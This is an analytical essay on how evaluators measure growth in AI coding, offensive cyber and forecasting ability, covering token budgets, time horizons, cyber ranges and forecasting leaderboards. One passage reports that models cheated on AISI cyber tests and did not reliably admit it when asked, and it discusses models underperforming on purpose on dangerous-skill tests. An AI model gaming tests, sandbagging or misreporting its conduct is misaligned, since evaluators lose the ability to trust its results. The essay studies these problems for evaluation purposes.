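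The Tournament leaderboard is the better guide to the accuracy of the best available forecasts. In July 2026, its top system came from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. A plain model, without these added steps, might reach that level much later than the full system did.

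The two leaderboards may become harder to keep separate. Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models could start searching for information, including market forecasts, without anyone telling them to.

### What a success costs

The cost of a fixed number of tokens varies, because prices differ between models and change over time. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

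The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success is often not the one with the highest success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its whole budget, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower budget and 167 million at the higher one. Someone who wanted as many successes as possible, no matter which tasks they came from, would do better with short attempts.

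An attacker who needs to break into a particular system can't switch to an easier target. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so shorter, cheaper attempts at them would have failed. Runs with the larger limit still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Comparing costs can also reveal improvements that don't show up in success rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's successful attacks on real software cost substantially less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular assumed the same price per token for both, so the saving reflects how the models used tokens. Using actual prices would show what an attacker pays, but a price cut would look like a gain in skill.

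### The curve of score against budget

Testing at many budgets avoids having to choose one in advance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with the same scaffold and ten attempts at each task. It compared scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at a much larger one.

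| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

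The small gains in software partly reflect budgets that were already large. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, however, stayed almost flat while the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath gain is imprecise because it was measured on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

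Two tests with equal token budgets can still differ in elicitation, because a model's score also depends on how it spends its tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 9.3 percentage points when they weren't told whether an answer was right, and by 25.2 points when they were. Splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the same change raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%.

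McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets across a wide range, because newer models can do more with large budgets. The newer models mostly solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. They used fewer tokens on only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis, which included a set of AISI's cyber tasks.

AISI later found that the cyber trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The larger budget raised the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

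These estimates are rough at the top end. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI explained its cap, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI had described. AISI estimated it with a penalised fit, which limits how extreme the curve can be when a model succeeds at almost everything. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because success rates on the same tasks also rose more for newer models.

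Extra tokens probably help forecasting less than hacking. AISI suggests they help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. A forecaster can check its sources and arithmetic but can't see the outcome before answering. Giving models 50 million tokens for each skill would equalise the budget, but the scores wouldn't reflect the same share of what models can do in each.

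### How a cap can make growth look slower

The figures below are invented for last year's model and use AISI's approximate horizons for this year's.

| Budget per task | Last year's best model | This year's best model | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens in both years | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 4 times | 6 months |
| 50 million tokens in both years | 1 hour | 14 hours | 14 times | 3.2 months |
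| 2.5 million last year, 50 million this year | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 28 times | 2.5 months |

The larger budget doubles the older model's horizon but multiplies the newer model's by seven. Growth is therefore slowest under the fixed cap. It looks fastest if testers made their best effort each year but didn't think of using 50 million tokens until the second year.

The 28-fold growth can't be divided neatly between the better model and the larger budget, because part of the newer model's advantage is its ability to use a larger budget. If the model changes first, it contributes a factor of 4 and the budget contributes a factor of 7. If the budget changes first, it contributes a factor of 2 and the model contributes a factor of 14, which is an equally correct calculation.

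The 14-hour horizon is more relevant to risk than the 2-hour one. Attackers don't have to respect a tester's cap, and a few tens of dollars per attempt won't deter many of them. If they could also have afforded 50 million tokens last year, the danger grew 14-fold by this measure, and the rest of the 28-fold increase comes from testers discovering that budgets matter. If they couldn't have afforded that many last year, the 28-fold figure is right. The capped trend is useful for checking whether models improved under unchanged conditions, but someone planning defences around it would prepare too slowly.

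### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can also express improvements in elicitation in a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement.

Testers take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance with an enhancement, such as a web browser or a better prompt. They then estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

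For example, Toolformer was a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. The tools therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20 on those tests. Most of the enhancements in the review were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Adding them typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, though some increased the compute needed to run the model, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

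Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10 times on mathematics and science benchmarks. For Anthropic's models, about half of the improvement came from the additional training and half from longer thinking during the test. The estimates for those models ranged from 1 to 100 times, depending on the benchmark and on how long the model could think. They rest on Epoch AI's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

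Estimates of yearly progress vary even more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grows over 10 times a year before enhancements and over 30 times with them, so enhancements would contribute about a factor of three. For algorithmic efficiency alone, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three to four times a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60. The higher estimate tracks the least training compute that any released model has used to reach a given benchmark score. Released models include improvements made after the main training run, which may explain part of the gap.

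*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that some innovations have a larger compute-equivalent gain in larger training runs, so their gain appears to grow over the years as runs get bigger.

Training compute isn't a fair unit for comparing fields, even though it has a true zero. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points to a coding score and 2 points to a forecasting score. A scaffold that adds 20 points in coding then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, while a search tool that adds only 4 points in forecasting has a gain of 100. The search tool's gain is larger because extra training does little for forecasting in this example. Davidson and colleagues found similarly uneven gains for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. That training had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, but no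 gain on many other language tests.

### What no adjustment can remove

Testers never know how much ability they have failed to draw out. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, they give only a lower bound on ability. If scores have flattened, the model may have reached its limit or the scaffold may be limiting it. HealthBench scores barely rose with total tokens, but allowing repeated answers increased the success rate by 14.2 points in a pass-or-fail version of the test. On ARC-AGI-3, more than a third of the possible score depended on an adapter. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with precautions starting below the capability level that developers consider dangerous.

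A model might also fail on purpose, for example because it recognises a test of dangerous skills. A larger budget wouldn't correct this, and the model's curve could look just like that of a model without the skill. If models held back more on hacking tests than on ordinary programming, growth in hacking would appear too slow. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in cyber tests attempted it, which inflates scores instead, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore can't determine whether a model failed on purpose just by asking it, although the cheating isn't evidence that models hide abilities.

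Developers also spend more effort on some skills than on others. Epoch AI expects them to keep concentrating on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and programming also has commercial value. Matching computing budgets during testing doesn't correct for years of extra training and tool-building for code. This difference in effort weakens any inference that foresight is inherently harder to improve, because nobody has observed how fast it would grow with the same investment. It doesn't affect comparisons of what today's systems can do.

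## How fast coding and offensive cyber skill have grown

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Researchers have mostly tracked its growth with METR's method, using hacking exercises in place of general software tasks. Sean Peters made the first such estimate in mid-2025. He found that the best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes and that horizons had doubled roughly every five months since 2019. Lyptus Research and AISI have since run larger studies.

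### Doubling times for hacking tasks

Lyptus tracked frontier models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. The 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds to about three hours over that period, according to The Decoder. Lyptus estimates that the horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. Clark notes that the two newest models were above both trend lines.

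AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell at first whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It later estimated a doubling time of 67 to 91 days with the same token limit, which favours a faster trend.

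| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI, later in 2026 | Releases of the previous year | 67 to 91 days | 16 to 44 times |

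### How the start date changes the answer

Growth looks faster in the studies that cover shorter and more recent periods. Lyptus's two figures come from the same tasks and differ only in whether they include models from before 2024. If horizons doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period but every 5.7 months from 2024, they must have doubled about every 14 months before that. Horizons would grow from three hours to a 40-hour working week, or 3.7 more doublings, by late 2027 at the faster rate and by early 2029 at the slower one.

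Coding progress has also sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Early start dates are also a problem because old models fail at almost everything. Peters and Lyptus both started in 2019, yet Peters's doubling time was about half as long as Lyptus's. A trend that doubles every five months and reaches six minutes in mid-2025 would have been at about a thirtieth of a second in late 2019. That is shorter than any task in Peters's study, while Lyptus's estimate for GPT-2 is 30 seconds. The early part of each trend therefore depends heavily on estimates of how long the easiest tasks take people. Peters estimated most task times with help from AI, while Lyptus had security professionals calibrate them.

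Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, which gave AISI a reason to start its window then that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. A one-year window is more up to date, but it includes few models, so one or two exceptional releases can change the result.

### How firm the recent estimates are

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six under the token limit, and on every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six.

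When a model almost never fails on the longest tasks available, testers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. The horizon estimates for the newest models therefore have wide upper error bars, and the evidence that the trend has become faster comes from these models.

The estimate from before Mythos is more robust. Leaving out any one model changes the doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. No single model is therefore responsible for the trend, but this check can't detect a mistake in the human times, because that would affect every model that attempted the same tasks.

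### Expert tasks and software flaws

AISI also sorts its cyber tasks by the experience they require, from apprentice to expert, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. No model completed an expert-level task until 2025. By the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos*, a report by gentic news. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%. The gap between the top two is too small to rank them with confidence, but both were well ahead of the other two.

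Epoch AI's June 2026 review found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit known software flaws, but Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos had brought a practical gain in finding new ones. The review put Mythos about seven months ahead of the cyber trend. If the same lead applied to AISI's horizons, which had been doubling every 4.7 months, Mythos's horizon would be 2.8 times as long as the trend predicted, with a range of 1.6 to 6.8 times based on the review's uncertainty interval.

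Tests of exploitation have since saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Both scores are for the same model, so the difference comes from the tests. Older flaws may be easier, or the model may have seen descriptions of them in training. A chart that switched from the old version to the new one would wrongly show a drop in skill.

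Hacking skills also improve by different amounts. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on its individual exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated network attacks it averaged 100%, up from 94%. On evading detection it scored 52%, up from 51%. The full size of the first two improvements is unknown because scores can't exceed 100%, but the evasion score had plenty of room to rise and hardly changed.

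### Simulated networks

A real intrusion requires many steps in the right order, which short exercises don't test. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of one range, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

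Results from ten attempts are imprecise. If both versions of Mythos were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better on The Last Ones by chance nearly one time in five. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence of improvement.

By July, the strongest closed models were completing The Last Ones, a cyber range, in six or seven of ten attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a British and American government assessment in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed it once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on this range.

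AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. The Last Ones is weakly defended and contains a route that its designers planted. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

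| Model | Zero Energy | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The hours in the table are the models' running time, so they can't be compared with time horizons. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

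GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this range is very probably above 78%. But a jump from no successes to all successes doesn't give a growth rate. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones yet never solved Zero Energy, so the two ranges are far apart in difficulty. AISI has built other ranges harder than The Last Ones, and comparing the same models on those could help show how much they improved. The Zero Energy results do show that models went from first completing a weakly defended network to reliably completing a hardened one in about seven months, whatever scale is used to measure capability. The two Astra models can no longer be told apart by success rate, but they still differ in running time and cost.

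The tests were also easier for the models than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need skilled defenders who can detect and respond to an attack, even though such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders.

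### Why the agreement with coding is weak evidence

AISI compared its February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time for hacking with METR's results on software tasks. It calculated that METR's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview in late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Both figures are close to the hacking estimate, and 4.2 months is within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI got for hacking by leaving out one model at a time, so the comparison doesn't show that either skill was growing faster.

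The two measurements overlap, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm both trends. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so its software trend is partly a cyber trend. Cyber suites also include ordinary programming. For example, NL2Bash, one of the seven benchmarks Lyptus used, tests whether models can turn plain English into terminal commands, an everyday task for programmers.

Coding and cyber tests both reward programming skill, even with no tasks in common. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of more general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Attackers already use the same products as programmers. In one real campaign described in *Sovereign by necessity?*, they built their system around a commercial coding agent. Both trends follow largely the same sequence of models, so if a new model is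 better at writing and debugging code, the horizon will rise in both fields at once.

The similar doubling times are good evidence that models are improving quickly at long computer tasks that software can check. They are much weaker evidence about skills that only hacking requires, such as evading detection, which barely improved in Irregular's tests. Equal doubling times also don't establish equal improvement without the slopes for both fields.

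Two capabilities can grow at similar rates while their levels differ widely. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks. Some of that difference may come from the testers' choices of tasks and budgets.

### Growth on real work

Benchmarks consist of tasks that testers can score, but companies can also measure how often agents finish the work that employees give them. OpenAI does this for its own researchers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judges whether the agents succeeded, and the analysis leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI groups the tasks by its estimate of how long they would take a person.

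By November, OpenAI had figures up to October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents finished without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

These four percentages allow a rough comparison with benchmark horizons. If the typical task in each group lies at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, then tasks in the second group are twice as long as those in the first. This doubling lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. Extending a line through each month's two results to 50% and 80% success gives the following horizons.

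| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew about as fast on OpenAI's internal work as horizons do on coding and hacking benchmarks, but the 80% horizon barely grew. This is because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the line relating success rate to task length and widened the gap between the two horizons.

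The slow growth of the 80% horizon is much less certain than the fast growth of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon of sixteen minutes is far below the two-hour minimum of the shorter group of tasks, so estimating it requires extending the line a long way. If agents had finished 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have doubled in under eight months instead of 19, while the 50% doubling time would have stayed close to five months.

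Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the strongest public case that benchmarks mislead. It compares the companies' internal data with METR-style horizons projected from models' ECI scores. For the same models at 80% success, the projected horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The projected horizon for the frontier on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections predict.

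Shorter horizons on real tasks don't by themselves mean slower growth. If they were always 33 times as short as the benchmark's, they would have the same doubling time and would trail by about 21 months at METR's doubling time of 4.2 months. Part of the gap may also come from whose working time is counted. METR uses the time newcomers need, which was 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers needed in Kwa and colleagues' test. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who know its code, this difference alone could reduce the factor of 33 to about 2 to 7.

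Naam's claim that the gap is widening would matter more for growth. But it covers only four months and uses the 80% horizon, which is sensitive to small errors. The benchmark side of the gap is also a projection, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Naam acknowledges another objection, that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

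### Whether the benchmark rate is the real one

OpenAI's internal results are the best reason to take the benchmark rate seriously. In seven months, the success rate doubled on its 2-to-4-hour tasks and nearly tripled on its 4-to-8-hour tasks. Researchers also gave agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If tasks of the same estimated length became more demanding, the success rates understate the improvement.

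However, benchmarks consist mostly of work that is easy to score and therefore easy to train on. Even within OpenAI's research, the estimated success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

Human help also makes agents look more independent than they are. OpenAI reported in September that a human had intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months. An employer who wants to leave an agent alone with a day's work should therefore give more weight to internal success rates than to a benchmark horizon.

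Hacking benchmarks may predict real performance better than coding benchmarks do, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked, both in a test and in practice. An attacker doesn't need code that colleagues can maintain, and can often try again or choose another target. For such an attacker, growth at 50% success matters more than growth at 80%. However, defenders can detect an intruder and cut off access after one mistake, and AISI's published trends don't measure how models perform under those conditions. The doubling times of a few months therefore describe progress against systems without active defenders. No comparable series exists for defended networks, where growth could be slower.

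## How fast foresight has grown

Foresight covers at least three abilities. The most familiar is forecasting public events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. The second is judging well when feedback comes late or never, as in choosing a research direction that may take years to produce results. The third is anticipating the side effects of one's own actions, such as predicting that deleting a folder to free up disk space will break another program.

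Only forecasting has a numerical record that covers several generations of models. For judgement, METR has published rough grades from two dates a year apart. Neither kind of measurement covers side effects.

### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

Every two weeks, ForecastBench tests models on 500 yes-or-no questions about future events, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of riots. One example is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One of these was whether the United States would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

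Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so a simple average of Brier scores would favour those who got easier questions. Bastani and colleagues therefore use a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, this estimate is the Brier score of the market price. If one forecaster averages 0.10 on questions where the market averaged 0.12, and another averages 0.06 where the market averaged 0.05, the first has the worse raw score but the better adjusted score, −0.02 against +0.01.

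For dataset questions, which have no market price, the Forecasting Research Institute estimates forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together, much as in item response theory.

In March 2026, the leaderboard switched to an index from 0 to 100, on which higher scores are better. Epoch AI explains that 100 is perfect, 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess and 0 is as wrong as possible. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out the formula for market questions from the benchmark's public code:

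index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

Here A is the forecaster's adjusted score and C is the average difficulty of all the market questions.

The index can rank forecasters on a given day, but adjusted Brier scores are better for measuring growth because the index also depends on C, which changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters made all their predictions in July 2024, and their adjusted score on market questions has stayed at −0.0173. In April 2026, C was about 0.056, which gave them an index of 80.3. By August, C had risen to 0.077 and their index had fallen 4.7 points to 75.6.

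### The trend on ForecastBench

In October 2025, superforecasters led ForecastBench with an adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year overall and 0.020 on dataset questions. At the overall rate, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

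Progress over shorter periods is less regular. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a January 2026 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, with a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 that ran a year later. Scores improved from 0.117 to 0.102, close to the trend. But in the eight months between GPT-4.5 and Grok, the gap with superforecasters narrowed only from 0.020 to 0.017 points, a gain of 0.003 compared with the 0.011 the trend predicts. This may be partly because copying market prices had improved GPT-4.5's score.

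The projected dates turned out to be fairly accurate:

| Questions | Parity date projected in October 2025 | Parity date projected in January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | November 2026 | November 2026 | Several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026 |
| Dataset | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | August 2026 | Cassi AI's system ranked above superforecasters in July 2026 |

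The overall result in July is a weaker claim than the projection, which concerned the date when models would reach the superforecasters' score. "Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, and a slightly worse system could easily meet that standard. The Forecasting Research Institute tested each leading system against the superforecasters and found p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 means that, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap in the superforecasters' favour at least as large as the one observed would still appear 14% of the time.

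If the 0.017-point gap closed completely between Grok's run in October 2025 and July 2026, the best systems improved by about 0.023 points a year, faster than the earlier trend. Better models would not explain all of the improvement, because Cassi AI had also refined how its system gathers and organises information.

Comparing AI with human forecasters gives a measure of speed that doesn't depend on the Brier scale. In autumn 2024, the public's median forecast ranked above every model. A year later it ranked 22nd, and by July 2026 several systems were roughly level with superforecasters. AI therefore took between 9 and 21 months to go from the public's level to that of superforecasters. This range is approximate because the institute changed its ranking method in October 2025, and the systems that reached the superforecasters' level used tools that the earlier models lacked.

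This was quicker than many people expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The July results don't settle those predictions, because beating the score is harder than matching it.

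### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with people forecasting at the same time. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It selects a team of the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that bots aren't chosen for lucky forecasts on the shared ones. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

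A head-to-head score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule from ForecastBench, so these points are not Brier points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
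| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

The first four results show no clear improvement. Metaculus points out that −15 lies inside all four intervals, so the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout. By spring 2026, the gap had shrunk by almost 19 points, far more than chance would explain. The change from spring to summer is too small to distinguish from noise.

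Any growth rate calculated from this series depends heavily on the starting quarter. The bots gained about 5.5 points a year when measured from the third quarter of 2024, but almost 20 points in little more than a year when measured from the second quarter of 2025. The six results are close to flat at first, then improve greatly at some point between mid-2025 and early 2026, a pattern that a straight line through them would miss.

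Some of that improvement could come from the questions, which are new each season. When both teams are almost certain of the right answer, their scores are nearly equal, so easier questions would narrow the gap. The confidence interval for spring 2026 is less than half as wide as the previous one, although the number of questions was similar, so the gap between the two teams' scores must have varied less from question to question. Either the bots had begun to forecast more like professionals, or the questions were less likely to produce disagreement.

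Individual rankings also suggest that the bots really improved. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, but in summer only four did. Rankings compare forecasters on the same questions, so easier questions would make the order noisier but would not automatically move bots past professionals.

The series tracks the best available systems rather than the models alone. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which give different models the same prompt and a summary of the news. In earlier tournaments, at least one of these bots always reached the top ten, and one based on OpenAI's o1 came first in early 2025. None did in spring 2026, because more elaborate systems had overtaken them. Better scaffolds, as well as better models, have therefore helped close the gap.

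The professionals may be improving too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If this makes them more accurate, a constant gap between them and the bots would mean that the bots had also improved.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July finding about a week after the Forecasting Research Institute published it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to how the human forecasts were made. The superforecasters worked largely alone and made a single set of forecasts in July 2024, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of 39 people's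 forecasts, which gains accuracy from averaging but not from discussion. AI systems have therefore matched a weaker form of superforecasting than the one Good Judgment sells.

The human baseline also depends on few questions. The leaderboard gives equal weight to market and dataset questions, so half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from the 57 market questions that have resolved. The latest AI systems answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. The institute warns that its statistical link to 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

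On market questions, however, the age of the forecasts doesn't by itself favour AI, because each forecast competes with the market price at the time. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.0173 points in 2024, and a May 2026 version of Cassi AI's system beat it by 0.0220 on later questions. The comparison is fair if beating the market is about as hard now as it was then. Dominus checked one reason it might not be, that the superforecasters had an unusually favourable mix of certain and uncertain questions, but correcting for the mix changed their score by only 0.0006.

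A new round of superforecasts would be a more direct test. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions. News coverage up to early December doesn't appear to include any results, but that is weak evidence that none exist.

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of an old baseline, and Good Judgment cited them as evidence that professionals still led "by a large margin". That was true up to mid-2025, but the leads in 2026 were only 1.25 and 0.26 points, and both could be due to chance.

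#### Chance among many entries

ForecastBench tests so many systems that one might match the superforecasters by luck, as a respondent to the February survey pointed out. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters clearly beat the market price.

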